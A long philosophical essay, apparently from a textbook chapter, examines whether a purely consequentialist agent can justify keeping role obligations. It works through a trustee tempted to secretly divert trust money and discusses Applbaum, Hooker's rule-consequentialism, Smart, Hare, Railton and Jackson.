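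Wasserman still thought the law should make the duty strict, because defence lawyers are often tempted to distrust their clients and accommodate the prosecution. If the law allowed exceptions, lawyers would soon make so many that the rule would have little effect, so the law may have to require more secrecy than is desirable to get enough. He concluded that Luban's chain suits legislators much better than individual lawyers. A legislator who changes the duty affects thousands of cases and can look for a less harmful version, whereas a lawyer in a particular case can only obey or break it. Wasserman suggested that breaches by lawyers, like acquittals by juries that defy the law, may be desirable only if the law continues to forbid them.

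He also thought the Lake Pleasant lawyers might have been right for another reason. If they had persuaded their client to talk by promising to keep his secret, that promise would bind them regardless of how much good the adversary system did. Many people will find this more convincing than an appeal to the system. But it bases the obligation on the promise rather than the institution, so an agent who serves only the general good must still ask what good keeping the promise does, as Smart did about the jockey club.

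Another worry is what professional life does to the people in it. The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom thought that legal and medical jargon creates an undesirable distance between professionals and their clients, and gives professionals too much power over them. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 26 Applbaum, "Professional Detachment"*, a set of teaching notes, connects this with Hannah Arendt's account of the trial of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, in which official language also detaches people from their own acts. The Lake Pleasant lawyers could describe their silence as "preserving a confidence" rather than as letting two families believe their children might come home.

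### The executioner of Paris

Arthur Isak Applbaum studied an extreme case of this detachment, Charles-Henri Sanson, who became chief executioner of Paris in 1778 at the age of 39. According to The Paris Review, the office had been in Sanson's family since his great-grandfather took it under pressure. Sanson served Louis XVI and then the revolutionary regimes that followed, and often executed the people he had recently worked for. In *Professional Detachment*, Applbaum (1995) imagines a debate in which Sanson defends himself against the writer Louis-Sébastien Mercier. The MIT notes follow the debate step by step.

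Mercier first objects that Sanson kills people for pay. Sanson replies that lawyers, doctors and soldiers also take pay, and that his profession has high standards of its own. He adds that if Mercier approves of capital punishment, Mercier can't consistently condemn the man who carries it out in his name. Mercier answers that the law may require executions, but it doesn't require any particular person to become an executioner.

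Mercier's more serious charge is that Sanson will kill for any master. Sanson denies that he is a mere instrument and says that he serves social order, which depends on the state's monopoly on killing. He would resign if the state became too unstable for his work to preserve order. He admits that he would execute an innocent man whom an authorised court had condemned. He says that many vengeful citizens were ready to kill Robespierre, but that only he, Sanson, could execute him.

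Mercier then proposes only that Sanson refuse some of the killings the courts order, not that he kill anyone they have spared. Sanson replies that refusing some would change the meaning of the rest. If he executed only the people he thought should die, he would be a killer who happened to agree with the courts rather than an executioner carrying out the law's sentences. He concludes that he must judge whether a life in the role is worthwhile, rather than judge each act the role requires.

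This is a better argument than repeating the rules, and the trustee can adapt it. If she leaves the fund alone only when her calculation favours doing so, she isn't really keeping the trust, even on the days when she complies. The beneficiary gets his money because she agrees that he should have it. Someone who values trusteeship for its own sake will see this as a loss. But an agent who serves only the general good can count the loss only if it makes somebody's life worse, and the stipulated figures already include every such effect.

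Judging the whole life instead of the single act also leaves out an option. Suppose a faithful career as a trustee would do 5,000 units more good than resigning. This is a good reason not to resign, but a career that was faithful except for one secret diversion would do 5,015 units more. Sanson reaches his conclusion only because he compares just two lives, one in the role and one out of it, while Mercier was asking him to consider the career with the diversion as well.

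Applbaum ended his study by suggesting that lawyers might accurately be called serial liars, because they repeatedly try to make others believe what they themselves think is false. Some lawyers replied indignantly that he had misdescribed their work. *Are Lawyers Liars?* (Applbaum, 1998) answers that the profession itself misdescribes the work. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid dishonesty, but a comment on them says that certain statements in negotiations, such as those about what settlement a client would accept, are not ordinarily taken as statements of material fact. A lawyer whose client would settle for $30,000 can apparently say that he won't take less than $50,000 without breaking the rule. Applbaum asks why anyone bothers to make such statements if nobody takes them as fact.

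Applbaum's general claim, developed at book length in *Ethics for Adversaries* (2000), is that "act and actor descriptions persist". A practice can give an act a new description, but the old one remains true. A player who steals a base is still a man running, and Sanson's executions were still killings. If deceiving someone is wrong, calling it zealous advocacy doesn't make it right. A lawyer has to show that deceiving this person is permissible, and she can't do that by citing her profession's rules alone.

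This weakens Rawls's defence of the trustee, since keeping the trust can also be described as leaving the patients without treatment. But the second description does not show that she acts wrongly. Applbaum was concerned with deceiving, coercing and killing people, and the trustee does none of these things to the patients. She fails to help them with money that she holds for someone else. A critic who concludes that this is wrong because she could have done more good has to assume the sole standard, which Applbaum rejects. Diverting the money to the clinic, however generous, would also still be taking it from a man who was entitled to it.

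### Good results from the system as a whole

Applbaum imagined two countries to show why a role needs further justification. In Badland, people selfishly cheat and harm one another. In neighbouring Roland, each person appoints a trustee to pursue his interests and serves as a trustee for somebody else. The same deceptions and injuries occur, but Rolanders are proud of themselves because each is faithfully doing his duty to a client. If the results are the same, a consequentialist has no reason to prefer Roland.

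The strongest defence of adversary roles is that real professions produce better results than Roland does. Lawyers, businesses and political candidates each pursue a narrow aim, and together they achieve something that nobody could by aiming at it directly. Applbaum distinguishes several forms of this claim. The boldest is that it is best for everyone to be partisan. A conditional form is that it might be better if nobody were partisan, but if some people are, everyone should be. The weakest, which he attributes to James Madison, is only that good institutions can neutralise the harm that partisans do.

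Invented figures for a court with two opposing lawyers show how the first two forms work. They give the number of correct verdicts in 100 trials.

| How the lawyers argue | If partisanship is best | If partisanship is best only as a response |
|---|---|---|
| Both are partisan | 90 | 90 |
| Both are even-handed | 80 | 95 |
| Only one is partisan | 70 | 70 |

In both columns, a lawyer who faces a partisan opponent and decides to be even-handed reduces the number of correct verdicts from 90 to 70. The gap in Luban's chain doesn't arise here, because her conduct affects the verdict in her own case and not just how well a distant institution works. A lawyer who doesn't know which side is right therefore has a strong consequentialist reason to argue only for her client, and she can keep the obligations of her role while fully understanding why she should.

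The difficulty comes when she is certain that the other side's witness is telling the truth and that she could make him look like a liar. The figure of 90 is an average over all trials, and she knows that in this one her partisanship would push the court towards the wrong verdict. A rule that required partisanship even here might still be the best rule for the profession, but that does not settle whether an agent who judges each act by its results should discredit the witness.

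Applbaum argues that anyone who defends a profession in this way must explain two things. The first is how the mechanism works, for example how misleading political advertising is supposed to lead to legitimate government. The second is why the good results of people acting on narrow aims give any one person a reason to act on such aims. It may be good that people hold a variety of conflicting beliefs, but that doesn't give anyone a reason to adopt a false one.

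He also argues that it can be permissible to allow something that would be wrong to do. The people who design a legal system may be right to allow tactics that a decent lawyer would refuse to use. This argument depends on a moral difference between doing harm and allowing it, which act-consequentialists reject. They can still reach a similar conclusion, because a designer's decision and a lawyer's decision have different results.

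Applbaum thinks that a professional must be able to give each person she harms a reason that person could reasonably accept, and that good overall results will seldom be enough. But he concedes that if a straightforward consequentialism is true, there can be no deep objection to an adversary profession whose benefits at least equal its burdens. That would justify keeping the profession but not every act it requires, because a profession can do good overall while some of those acts do harm.

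A trustee has no opponent, but she can still appeal to a division of labour. Her job is to look after one man's money, while governments, charities and hospitals look after the sick. If they are doing their jobs well, the clinic should already have the money it needs, and her tenth would do less good there than it does the beneficiary, so she would have no conflict to resolve. In the case as described, the patients still stand to gain 25 units from her money, so the other institutions have left some of the need unmet. She has good reason to send the clinic's letter on to them first, but their existence gives her much less reason to leave the fund alone once she knows that none of them will pay.

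## Judging rules instead of single acts

Rawls's reformer had a good reason to keep the rule against diverting trust money, but it did not give the trustee a reason to obey the rule when she could break it in secret. Rule-consequentialists try to supply one. They hold that an act is right or wrong because of the rules it keeps or breaks, and they judge only the rules by their results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) names George Berkeley as arguably the first philosopher to hold this view. Berkeley wrote in 1712 that the good of mankind should guide us in framing moral rules, but that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule". If he was right, the trustee only has to know that the best rules forbid the diversion, whether or not she can find any harm it would do.

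### Hooker's definition

The leading recent version comes from Brad Hooker's book *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000). Driver (2002) quotes its definition in full in a review with the same title. On Hooker's definition, an act is wrong if and only if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one that would have the highest expected value if the overwhelming majority of people everywhere, in each new generation, internalised it, so that it shaped their motives and habits as well as their beliefs. A code's expected value is the sum of the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, including all the burdens of getting people to internalise the code. If two codes tie for first place, we choose the one closer to conventional morality.

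Hooker measures value in well-being and gives some extra weight to the worst off, a small departure from counting everyone impartially. This extra weight could affect the trustee's case only if we knew whether the beneficiary or the patients were worse off, so we can ignore it here.

Hooker also wrote the later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism*, which explains the other details. If everyone accepted and followed the rules, rules about punishment would be useless and the best code would leave them out. He therefore imagines that about 90 per cent of people accept the code, and admits that the exact figure is somewhat arbitrary. He considers only new generations because otherwise a bad existing morality would count in its own favour. If people already believe that women should be subservient to men, changing their minds is hard, and Hooker does not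 want that difficulty to count against a better code.

Holly Smith pointed out in 2010 that the results also depend on what the other 10 per cent believe. Dale Miller and others have since proposed asking which code would be best to teach everyone, given that some people will learn it badly. That avoids having to choose a percentage.

The burden of teaching a code can change which code is best. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a simple code A is worth *n* once people accept it, and a more complicated code B is worth *n* + 5. Getting people to accept A subtracts 1 from its value, and getting them to accept B subtracts 7. The net value is *n* − 1 for A and *n* − 2 for B, so A is the better code.

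Hooker thinks the best code would contain familiar rules against assault, theft, promise-breaking and lying. It would also require people to look after their families and friends, to help others in general, and to prevent disasters even if that means breaking other rules.

### What the code requires of a trustee

The rules against theft and promise-breaking already cover most of what a trustee owes. In the invented figures for Rawls's reformer, letting trustees justify diversions by the general good led to a loss of 750 units a year. A code that forbids diversions avoids that loss. Unless some other code has better results, the trustee ought not to divert the fund.

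This obligation binds her even when breaking it would do more good. The argument for it is not circular, because the 750 units are lost whether or not any particular diversion is wrong. Secrecy does not weaken the obligation, since the value of a code does not depend on whether anyone discovers this one act. She also can't escape it by stepping out of her role, as the batter did when he dropped his bat, because the code applies to people whatever their role.

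Similar arguments support other roles, such as that of a parent. Hooker argues that children need someone who knows them well to take special responsibility for them, and that their parents are normally the most inclined to do so. The best code therefore requires parents to take a special interest in their own children, even though their time and money would often do more good elsewhere.

The rule about disasters is harder to apply. Driver points out that the world is full of apparent disasters that money could relieve. In her example, Molly could save hundreds of children from going blind by giving her whole fortune to Oxfam. Hooker's code does not seem to require this, because it limits how much people must give up over their lives.

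That limit does not protect a trust, because a trustee who gave the money to the clinic to save hundreds of children's sight would be giving up the beneficiary's money, not her own. There is nearly always such a clinic somewhere, so the disaster rule might require trustees to break their trusts all the time. Hooker could reply that a rule with this effect would not belong in the best code, because few people would set up trusts if trustees had to spend the money on the worst current emergency. The best code would presumably set a higher threshold for diverting trust money, but a trustee would have to guess where it was.

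Christopher Woodard argued in 2022 that the disaster rule marks the point at which the ordinary reason to prevent harm outweighs the reasons on the other side, rather than identifying a separate kind of reason. Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, defends the theory even if that point is vague. The vagueness doesn't matter in the trustee's case, because her 15 units fall well short of any plausible threshold.

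### Smart's altered almanac

Suppose that keeping a certain rule has the best possible results in 99 per cent of cases, and that someone knows her case is one of the exceptions. Smart objected that theories of this kind would require her to obey the rule anyway. He thought it "monstrous" to say that she should, and called doing so "superstitious rule-worship".

Smart compared moral rules to a sailor's almanac in reply to John Stuart Mill. Mill said that sailors go to sea with the almanac's calculations already done, and that people similarly go through life with their minds made up on common moral questions. Smart objected that the real almanac always gives the same answer as the long calculation behind it, whereas moral rules have exceptions. To make the cases match, he imagined that the sun, moon and planets occasionally behave irregularly. The almanac then gives the ship's correct position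 in only 99 per cent of cases, while a long calculation from the original data gives it every time.

Sailors without time to do the calculation could sensibly use this almanac. But a navigator who had done the calculation, was sure of it, and found a different result in the almanac would be foolish to steer by the almanac. The trustee is in the same position as this navigator, because she has compared 115 with 100 and her case is defined so that she cannot be mistaken.

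A rule-consequentialist can point out that moral rules do good partly because people know that others accept them, whereas a ship's position doesn't depend on what sailors believe. Suppose ships avoid each other in fog because every captain expects the others to steer by the almanac, even where it is wrong. A captain who corrected for an error without telling the others might then cause a collision.

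Smart answered this in his discussion of driving on the left. He thought the rule is only evidence of what other drivers will probably do, though it seems to be a reason in itself for keeping left, because either side would do as long as everyone chose the same one. In a country of anarchists who always did the opposite of what they were told, we would be justified in driving on the right. By the same reasoning, the captain should follow the almanac when other ships are nearby and trust his own calculation when there are none. The trustee should also trust her own calculation, since nobody will know what she does with the tenth.

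The disaster rule meets Smart's objection when a great deal is at stake, but his objection applies whenever breaking a rule would prevent avoidable misery. He could not see why it should matter that an act belongs to a class of acts that usually have the best results. He compared this to picking a man to play for Australia because all his brothers had been picked.

### Writing the exceptions into the rule

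If a rule has worse results in some cases, the natural remedy is to amend it. This leads to the collapse objection, best known from David Lyons's *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965).

In the trustee's case, people would do more good by following the rule "Keep the fund for the beneficiary" if it added "except when a clinic could secretly do 15 more units of good with a tenth of it". The same reasoning justifies an exception for every other case in which deviating from the rule would do more good. With all these exceptions, the rule requires the same acts as act-consequentialism. Rule-consequentialism would then be a more complicated way of reaching the same verdicts, and the trustee ought to pay the clinic.

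Smart mentioned a shorter route to the same conclusion. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin had allowed people to judge an act on its merits when two rules conflict. If "do whatever has the best results" is one of the rules, it will conflict with some other rule whenever keeping that rule is not best, so the choice will always depend on the results.

Hooker replies that Lyons's objection depends on comparing the results of complying with different rules, when it should depend on comparing the results of accepting them. Children could not learn a code with an enormous number of exceptions. People who did learn it would be tempted to think that an exception applied whenever they stood to gain from one. Knowing this, people would have little confidence that others would keep promises or leave their property alone. The single rule "Maximize the good" would be short enough to learn, but Hooker thinks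 trust would break down once people knew that everyone accepted it.

This loss of assurance can make the amended rule worse than the plain one even if trustees never misjudge an exception. Suppose 1,020 people would set up trusts under the plain rule but only 1,000 of them would under the amended one, and each missing trust means 80 fewer units of good. Of the 1,000 remaining trusts, 100 each offer a chance to gain 15 units by diverting money. The amended rule then gains 1,500 units from diversions and loses 1,600 from missing trusts, so the plain rule is better by 100 units.

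The calculation would be the same if all 100 diversions were secret, because the rule itself puts off the 20 people. If nearly everyone in a society accepts an exception for undetectable diversions, they must know that it exists. This gives rule-consequentialism a real advantage over the appeals to example and confidence, which all failed once the trustee's act was secret.

If the amended rule put off only 10 people, however, it would be 700 units better before subtracting the burden of teaching it. If that burden were small enough, Hooker's theory would require trustees to make the diversions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics object to basing familiar moral rules on such facts at all, because they think some of these rules would be justified whatever the facts were.

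The part of the reply that relies on the effort of teaching rules is especially open to this objection. Woollard quotes a 2005 version of the definition in which Hooker leaves out any generation that comes after a development that makes complex or demanding codes much easier to internalise. This stops such a development from changing the rules. But if people could one day learn a thousand exceptions in an afternoon, it would be strange for what they may do to depend on how slowly their ancestors learned. Even then, they might need simple rules to rely on each other, so the argument from assurance could still hold.

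Hooker's reply shows that his theory can differ from act-consequentialism in practice, and it probably does in the trustee's case. But he then has to say that an act can be wrong even though it would do the most good.

### The charge of incoherence

Critics argue that a consequentialist cannot consistently say this. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A rule-consequentialist is committed above all to maximising the good.
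2. Someone with that commitment cannot consistently require one act when she knows that another would do more good.
3. Rule-consequentialism sometimes requires an act even though another would do more good.
4. So a rule-consequentialist's commitments are inconsistent.

Hooker cannot deny premise 3, because his reply to the collapse objection depends on it. Most philosophers between the mid-1960s and the mid-1990s thought this dilemma refuted the theory. Arneson (2005), himself a critic, credits Hooker with unsettling that consensus.

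Hooker denies premise 1. He describes an agent whose basic moral motive is to do what is impartially defensible. She believes that acting on impartially justified rules is impartially defensible, and that rule-consequentialism is the best account of which rules those are. She therefore violates none of her commitments when she keeps a rule that it would be better to break. Hooker argues that the theory does not contain the commitment in premise 1 either, because it consists of only two claims: that we should select rules solely for their consequences, and that these rules determine which kinds of act are wrong.

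The two claims are consistent, but we can still ask why anyone who accepts the first should accept the second. *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* quotes Wiland's complaint that this is "rather arbitrary". If these rules are correct because of their good results, it is odd to refuse to judge acts by the good they do.

Hooker answers that he supports rule-consequentialism by its fit with considered moral judgements, not by deriving it from the value of good results. Like Ross's list of duties, it endorses rules that most people already find plausible, but it also gives them a single impartial justification, which Ross's list does not. Hooker admits that his defence looks weaker if someone argues for rule-consequentialism from a prior commitment to judging things by their consequences. That commitment is very close to the one in premise 1.

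Card (2007), in *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism*, argued that the old dilemma still has force against Hooker's version. Hooker (2007), in *Rule-consequentialism and Internal Consistency*, replied that wanting a theory to organise our convictions and justify them impartially is a standard for choosing between theories, not a value on the same level as good results. He also distinguished a standing commitment to do good for others from an overarching commitment to maximise the good. A trustee with only the first commitment might send the clinic part of her own salary every month and never consider sending it the beneficiary's money.

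### What the reply costs

Such a trustee keeps her obligation, understands its justification and has consistent beliefs. But she also counts something other than the general good as a reason. If someone asks why she won't pay the clinic from the fund, she will say that an impartially justified rule forbids it, and she considers this reason enough even when she knows that paying would do more good.

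An agent who serves only the general good cannot give Hooker's reply, because Premise 1 is true of her by description. She can agree that a society that accepts the plain rule would be better off than one that accepts the amended rule. But her own choice this afternoon is between 115 and 100, and it will not change which rule society accepts.

Hooker's theory seems to rely on more than the general good. The general good alone decides which rules are best, but it does not explain why we should use it to judge only rules and not acts as well. Hooker stops at rules because the resulting verdicts fit our convictions, including the conviction that it is wrong to steal or break a promise for the sake of slightly more good. Ross relied on the same conviction when he compared 1,000 units of good with 1,001, and Smart refused to trust it.

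The argument from rule-consequentialism to trustees' obligations is not circular, because Hooker's evidence for the theory is much broader than the judgement that trustees ought to keep their trusts. It includes judgements about assault, lying, friendship and how much people must sacrifice for strangers. Someone could accept the theory because of those judgements and then use it to work out what trustees owe. But the argument will not persuade someone who thinks that only results give reasons, since many of those judgements also condemn acts that would do slightly more good.

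David Copp proposed a different foundation for rule-consequentialism in a 2020 article defending it against the charge of rule-worship. He and Susan Wolf argue that the view that morality is a social practice with a particular function may lead us to rule-consequentialism. If they are right, a trustee might say that moral wrongness consists in breaking a rule of the best shared code. Hooker returns to collapse, rule-worship and incoherence in *Rule-consequentialism's essence and rationale* (2026). He thinks that this view of morality's function itself needs support from our considered judgements.

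Smart had also answered Copp's kind of argument in advance. He wrote that if his opponents wanted to use the word "morality" more narrowly than he did, he would let them and go on asking what it was most rational to do. A trustee who accepted Copp's account would know that diverting the money was morally wrong. But if the general good were her only reason for doing anything, she would still need to know what good avoiding this particular wrong would do.

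## Keeping the general good out of everyday decisions

Hooker protected the trustee's obligation by changing the standard of right action. Many consequentialists would rather keep the standard and change how the trustee makes decisions. They say that diverting the money is right whenever it does the most good, but that a trustee who kept trying to identify those cases would do more harm than one who simply kept her trusts. If so, the general good itself gives her a reason to think about it very little at work.

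Sidgwick did not think people had to aim at general happiness, although he used it as a strict standard for judging acts. Skelton (2019), in *Late Utilitarian Moral Theory and Its Development*, points out that Jeremy Bentham and Mill defined right acts by their tendency to promote happiness, whereas Sidgwick looked at what an act actually brings about. For Sidgwick, an act of a usually beneficial kind is therefore wrong if something else would have produced more happiness on this occasion. But he argued that if experience shows that people produce more general happiness by acting from other motives, a utilitarian should prefer those motives. Skelton notes that he also thought a utilitarian has to start from the morality people already have, because nobody can give them a completely new one.

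R. M. Hare gave the view its best-known form in *Moral Thinking* (1981), which distinguishes two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people apply fairly simple principles they were brought up with, such as keeping promises, and feel bad when they break them. At the critical level, they work out what would be best for everyone affected in a particular case. Hare imagined an "archangel" with complete knowledge and no bias, who would need only critical thinking, and a "prole" who could not do any. Real people are partly like both. Hare thought we should use critical thinking to choose which principles to live by and to settle conflicts between them, and otherwise follow the principles.

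Unlike any real trustee, the one in the example has an archangel's knowledge for an afternoon.

### How often the trustee would be wrong

Moore's main argument for never breaking a useful rule rests on probability. If keeping a rule is best in the great majority of cases, it is probably best in any particular case too. Someone who breaks the rule has to trust her own estimate over that general probability, and Moore thought such estimates were too uncertain to justify this. They also tend to be biased, because someone considering breaking a rule usually wants something she would get by breaking it.

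Whether "never" is justified depends on how good the trustee's judgement is. Suppose deviating from her role would be better in 5 per cent of her decisions, and she recognises 90 per cent of these cases. Suppose also that in 10 per cent of the cases where keeping to the role is best, she mistakenly thinks deviating would be better.

In 10,000 decisions, deviating from the role is better in 500, and she recognises 450 of them. Keeping to the role is better in the other 9,500, but she mistakenly thinks deviating is better in 950 of them. So deviating seems better to her 1,400 times, and she is right in 450 of those cases, or about 32 per cent.

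As before, a justified diversion gains 15 units and a mistaken one loses 30, so diverting the money has the better expected result only if she is right more than two-thirds of the time. She is right only 32 per cent of the time, so she should keep to her role even when deviating seems better. If her false-alarm rate fell to 1 per cent, she would be right about 83 per cent of the time and should deviate when that seems better.

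| False alarms | Times deviating seems better | Share that really are better | Result of deviating each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,400 | 32% | −21,750 |
| 5% | 925 | 49% | −7,500 |
| 1% | 545 | 83% | +3,900 |

The break-even point is a false-alarm rate of about 2.4 per cent. Her ability to recognise the real cases matters much less. Cases in which she should keep to the role are 19 times as common as cases in which she should depart from it, so even if she never missed a real case, a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent would make her right only about 34 per cent of the times she decided to depart.

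This helps Moore in one respect, because the rarer the real exceptions are, the better her judgement has to be. If deviating were better in only 1 per cent of cases and her false-alarm rate were 1 per cent, she would be right slightly less than half the times she judged that she should deviate, so she should keep the role after all.

But Railton (1984) points out in a footnote to *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* that the amounts at stake matter as well as the frequency of error. If a mistaken diversion lost only 5 units instead of 30, the trustee would need to be right just over a quarter of the time. With a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, she is wrong about twice as often as she is right, so she should then deviate whenever deviating seemed better.

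She could also ask a colleague for a second opinion. Suppose he has the same error rates, his mistakes are independent of hers, and she deviates only when both of them favour it. They will both favour it correctly in 405 of the 10,000 cases and mistakenly in 95, so she will be right 81 per cent of the times she deviates, for an overall gain of 3,225 units. Two judges can therefore be reliable enough together even if neither is alone. In practice their mistakes would seldom be independent, since they read the same letters from the same clinics and may both be swayed by sympathy for sick children. Consulting him would also make the diversion harder to keep secret.

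The defence therefore gets weaker as judgement improves. It implies that a careless trustee should keep the obligations of her role without exception, while an excellent one should break them whenever she sees a good enough reason. A trustee with 30 years of excellent decisions behind her would be allowed to divert funds when her trainee would not. Most people think that a trustee's duty binds both of them, and if anything we expect more from the experienced one.

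Moore could answer that nobody is excellent at this, and that people who think they are excellent are especially dangerous. He may be right about most of them, but this is an empirical claim about trustees. Someone could test it, at least roughly, by comparing trustees' predictions about proposed diversions with what later happened to the clinics and the beneficiaries. If some trustees almost never had false alarms, his argument would no longer apply to them, because they would know when to make an exception, as Smart's navigator would know when the almanac was wrong.

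### Benefits that calculation destroys

A trustee with perfect judgement might still have reasons not to calculate. Railton observes that in some emergencies the best result requires someone to act too quickly to compare the options, so a consequentialist should train himself to respond promptly. Other decisions, such as which shoelace to tie first, are too trivial to be worth the effort. Settled habits also prevent an endless regress, in which someone who insists on calculating how long to spend on each decision must first calculate how long to spend on that calculation, and so on.

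Calculating can also interfere with the act itself. Railton's examples include a timid employee who will lose his nerve if he deliberates about asking for a raise, and a tightrope walker who must not stop to reflect on how valuable his concentration is.

Philip Pettit and Geoffrey Brennan went further in *Restrictive Consequentialism* (1986). They argued that some benefits are "calculatively elusive", meaning that an agent loses them by calculating. For example, a man who works out whether a spontaneous compliment would please his wife can no longer give her a spontaneous one. A consequentialist who wants such benefits therefore has to restrict his calculating. Pettit has since argued more generally that consequentialism stops conflicting with human psychology once it takes account of the goods we ought to care about.

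The most familiar cases involve close relationships. Railton describes John, who looks after his wife, Anne, very well. When a friend praises him for this, John explains that people should help each other when they are in a specially good position to do so, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone else. Everything he says is true, but Anne might reasonably be hurt, because she would have hoped he did it partly for her sake. John habitually views his marriage from an impersonal standpoint. Railton calls this a form of alienation, and it deprives both John and Anne of something valuable.

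Much of this may not carry over to a trustee. Anne wants a certain kind of attention from John, and she gets less of it if he is calculating. A beneficiary mostly wants his money to be there. His school fees buy the same schooling even if the trustee pays them only after checking that nothing else would do more good. He may worry about whether he can rely on the trustee next year, but not about whether the trustee is fond of him.

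Calculating doesn't reduce the benefit of the diversion either. The clinic's patients gain 25 units whether the trustee acts on impulse or after a week of calculation, whereas the tightrope walker falls if he thinks about the wrong thing. So the case for keeping the general good out of one's thoughts is much stronger for parents, spouses and friends than for people who manage funds.

### Railton's sophisticated consequentialist

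Railton's solution for John starts by distinguishing subjective from objective consequentialism. Subjective consequentialism tells an agent, whenever he faces a choice, to try to work out which act would do the most good and then do it. Objective consequentialism says only that the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good, and leaves open how the agent should think. A sophisticated consequentialist is committed to leading an objectively consequentialist life but not to any particular way of making decisions.

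Railton compares him to a competitive tennis player whose obsession with winning is ruining his game. A coach tells him to concentrate on the play itself. He does, comes to love the game more for its own sake, and wins more often. He still knows that he wants to win, and he would have gone back to his old approach if his results had not improved. But he no longer thinks about winning while he plays.

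Juan has this structure in his marriage. When asked why he does so much for his wife, Linda, he says he loves her. He gives a further reason only when a friend presses him about needier people. He then says that the world is better when people can have relationships like theirs, and that nobody could have them if everyone kept asking who had the greatest need. Juan doesn't usually act in order to do what is right, but he would try to live differently if he came to think his way of life was morally indefensible. Railton calls this a counterfactual condition, because it concerns what Juan would do if things were different.

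A trustee could be like Juan. She could look after the fund because it belongs to the beneficiary and she has agreed to do so. She could think about the clinic's patients only when she asks, perhaps once a year, whether she should remain a trustee.

Railton also considered what happens when Juan's love for Linda conflicts with the general good. Juan and Linda work in different cities and normally meet every other week. One week she seems low, and he decides to make an extra trip. He knows that the fare would do more good if he sent it to Oxfam for a well in a drought-stricken village, even after counting Linda's unhappiness and his own guilt. He could donate the money if he tried, but because of his character he won't try.

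Railton thinks Juan acts wrongly in visiting Linda. But to write the cheque instead, Juan would have had to be less devoted to her, and he might then have become cynical and self-centred and done less good over his life. So Juan may be right to have a character that sometimes leads him to do wrong knowingly. Railton thought Sidgwick was "uncharacteristically confused" in writing that a utilitarian must always condemn a man who knowingly does anything other than what he believes is best for general happiness.

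This could apply to the trustee as follows, using the figures from the error calculation. Suppose she can be either firm, and never divert money, or flexible, and divert it whenever that seems better, with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. Over 1,000 decisions, flexibility would lose 2,175 units. If she knows for certain when the clinic's letter arrives that diverting the tenth would gain 15 units, she loses those 15 units by being firm, but firmness is still the better character to have.

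This argument does not beg the question, because the 2,175 units are lost whatever we think of diverting trust money. But it gives the trustee a reason to be firm in general, not a reason to leave the fund alone today. Railton supposes that writing the cheque would not change Juan's character, so only the trip's own effects could count in its favour, and they are worse than the cheque's. His theory likewise implies that the trustee ought to send the money, and that she would be a worse trustee if she were the kind of person who would send it.

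Railton mentions a rare exception in which a single departure might completely destroy a valuable disposition, and then departing may not have been best. In the trustee's case, the original figures already include any such harm.

Some critics question the first half of the argument, that results determine which character is best. In *The Ambitions of Consequentialism*, McElwee doubts that a theory designed for acts should extend directly to motives, rules and character traits. If he is right, the trustee's loyalty might be admirable for reasons unrelated to the 2,175 units. But an agent that serves only the general good could not use those reasons.

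### Looking after a section of the crowd

The arguments from error and character support firm habits of many kinds, but they do not explain why a role should tie an agent to particular people. Jackson (1991) offers an explanation in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, which responds to the objection that consequentialism leaves no room for people's special concern for their families and friends. He argues that because our knowledge is limited, we will often do the most good by concentrating on a small group of people we know well.

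His main illustration is a police inspector who has to control the crowd at a football match. On the scatter plan, every officer moves around the ground and does whatever good he can. On the sector plan, the inspector gives each officer a section of the crowd to look after. The sector plan is usually better, even though nobody thinks the people in one section matter more than those in another. An officer who stays in one place learns who is drunk and who is only loud, and the spectators get to know him. He is also less likely to duplicate his colleagues' work.

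To illustrate the last advantage, suppose ten officers each choose one of ten sections at random. Each section then has a probability of 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, of having no officer. On average, between three and four sections will be unguarded while others have two or three officers. Real officers would not choose at random, but they might leave even more sections unguarded by all running towards the same fight.

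Trusteeship seems to divide responsibility the way a sector plan does. The trustee knows the beneficiary's debts, his health and how he handles money, and someone else is supposed to be looking after the patients. She can accept this explanation of her role without divided loyalty, just as an officer who knows exactly why the inspector gave him section seven can easily treat it as his responsibility.

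Jackson's view of what people ought to do also differs from Railton's. He describes a doctor, Jill, who has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of the other two will cure him and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which. Jill obviously ought to prescribe drug A, even though she knows that another drug would have better results. Jackson concludes that what an agent ought to do depends on the expected value of her options given what she believes, rather than on what would turn out best.

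If a trustee is right 32 per cent of the time, a diversion that seems better to her has an expected value of 0.32 × 15 − 0.68 × 30, a loss of about 15.5 units. On Jackson's theory she therefore ought to leave the fund alone, even if diverting it would in fact turn out better this time. Hare and Moore would say only that leaving it alone is the sensible policy. Railton states his theory in terms of actual results, though he thinks his main arguments would also work with expected ones.

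But Jackson thought that an officer whose own section is quiet should go and help if he sees people getting hurt in the next one. The trustee's beneficiary is in no trouble and the clinic's letter is reliable, so by this analogy the trustee should help too. Expected value gives the same answer. Once she knows that the choice is between 115 and 100, she no longer has the limited knowledge that made the sector plan attractive.

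Others doubt that special concern is as efficient as Jackson needs it to be. Mulgan (1994), in *The Demands of Consequentialism*, traces arguments like his back to Mill and Sidgwick, and objects that aid agencies can do more good with our money than we can. A donor doesn't need to know the people he helps if an agency does. Similarly, the trustee knows nothing about kidney disease, but the clinic does, and she only has to send the money. A post on the blog Crooked Timber (2003) also calls Jackson's claims about efficiency bold. It proposes instead that we consider what sort of world we would choose if we did not know our place in it, and claims that we would choose one where parents love their own children. This avoids the claim about efficiency, but it judges whole worlds rather than single acts, so it needs the same kind of defence as Hooker's theory.

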